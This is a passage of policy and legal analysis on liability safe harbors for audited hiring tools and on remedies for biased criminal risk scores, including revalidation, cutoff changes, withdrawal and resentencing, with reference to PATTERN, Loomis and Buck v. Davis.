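The argument against a safe harbor for audited companies is that they would do the cheapest test that qualified. New York's hiring audits show that a required audit can reveal very little. A safe harbor based on audits like those would protect companies whose tools are biased and leave the people those tools rejected without a remedy.

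Limited protection from liability seems best. A company that used an independent auditor, published the counts and fixed the problem by a deadline could avoid fines and punitive damages, but would still have to compensate the people it harmed. Another option is confidential inspection, as when bank examiners see lenders' tests without making them public. Black and colleagues say this can encourage candor. However, the secrecy also keeps outsiders from learning whether the inspections work.

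### Remedies for a biased risk score

A court system that learns its risk tool is biased can usually change it without a lawsuit. The mildest remedy is revalidation, in which researchers check the scores against recent local cases and the vendor adjusts the weights. Revalidation can fix a tool that overstates women's risk, but it can't remove bias that comes from uneven policing.

Officials can also change the thresholds or the consequences of a score. In early 2022 NPR reported that errors in PATTERN, a tool that helps determine which federal prisoners can earn early release, had put about 14,000 people in the wrong risk category. The Justice Department issued a corrected version with new cutoffs that year. A county that uses the Public Safety Assessment can ease the conditions attached to a mid-range score without changing the tool.

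Withdrawing the tool makes sense if it is inaccurate for local defendants or nobody can explain its scores. But withdrawal won't necessarily make decisions fairer, since judges have their own biases, and the studies in Virginia and Dane County suggest that it would often change little.

None of these steps helps someone already in prison. A defendant who wants a new sentence generally has to show that the judge relied on false information, and the state can reply that the sentence would have been the same without it, as the trial judge said in Loomis. A finding that a tool overstates a group's risk doesn't show that it overstated a particular defendant's, so the lawyer needs a corrected score for that person.

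Courts are much more willing to act when a prediction openly uses race. At Duane Buck's 1997 murder trial in Texas, a psychologist called by Buck's own lawyer testified that being Black made Buck more likely to be violent in the future, and the jury sentenced him to death. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled in Buck's favor, and he later received a life sentence.

A state that corrects a tool could find the affected people itself instead of waiting for appeals. If it rescored 4,000 people and 300 dropped out of the high-risk category, 120 of them still in prison, public defenders could begin with the cases where the judge mentioned the score.
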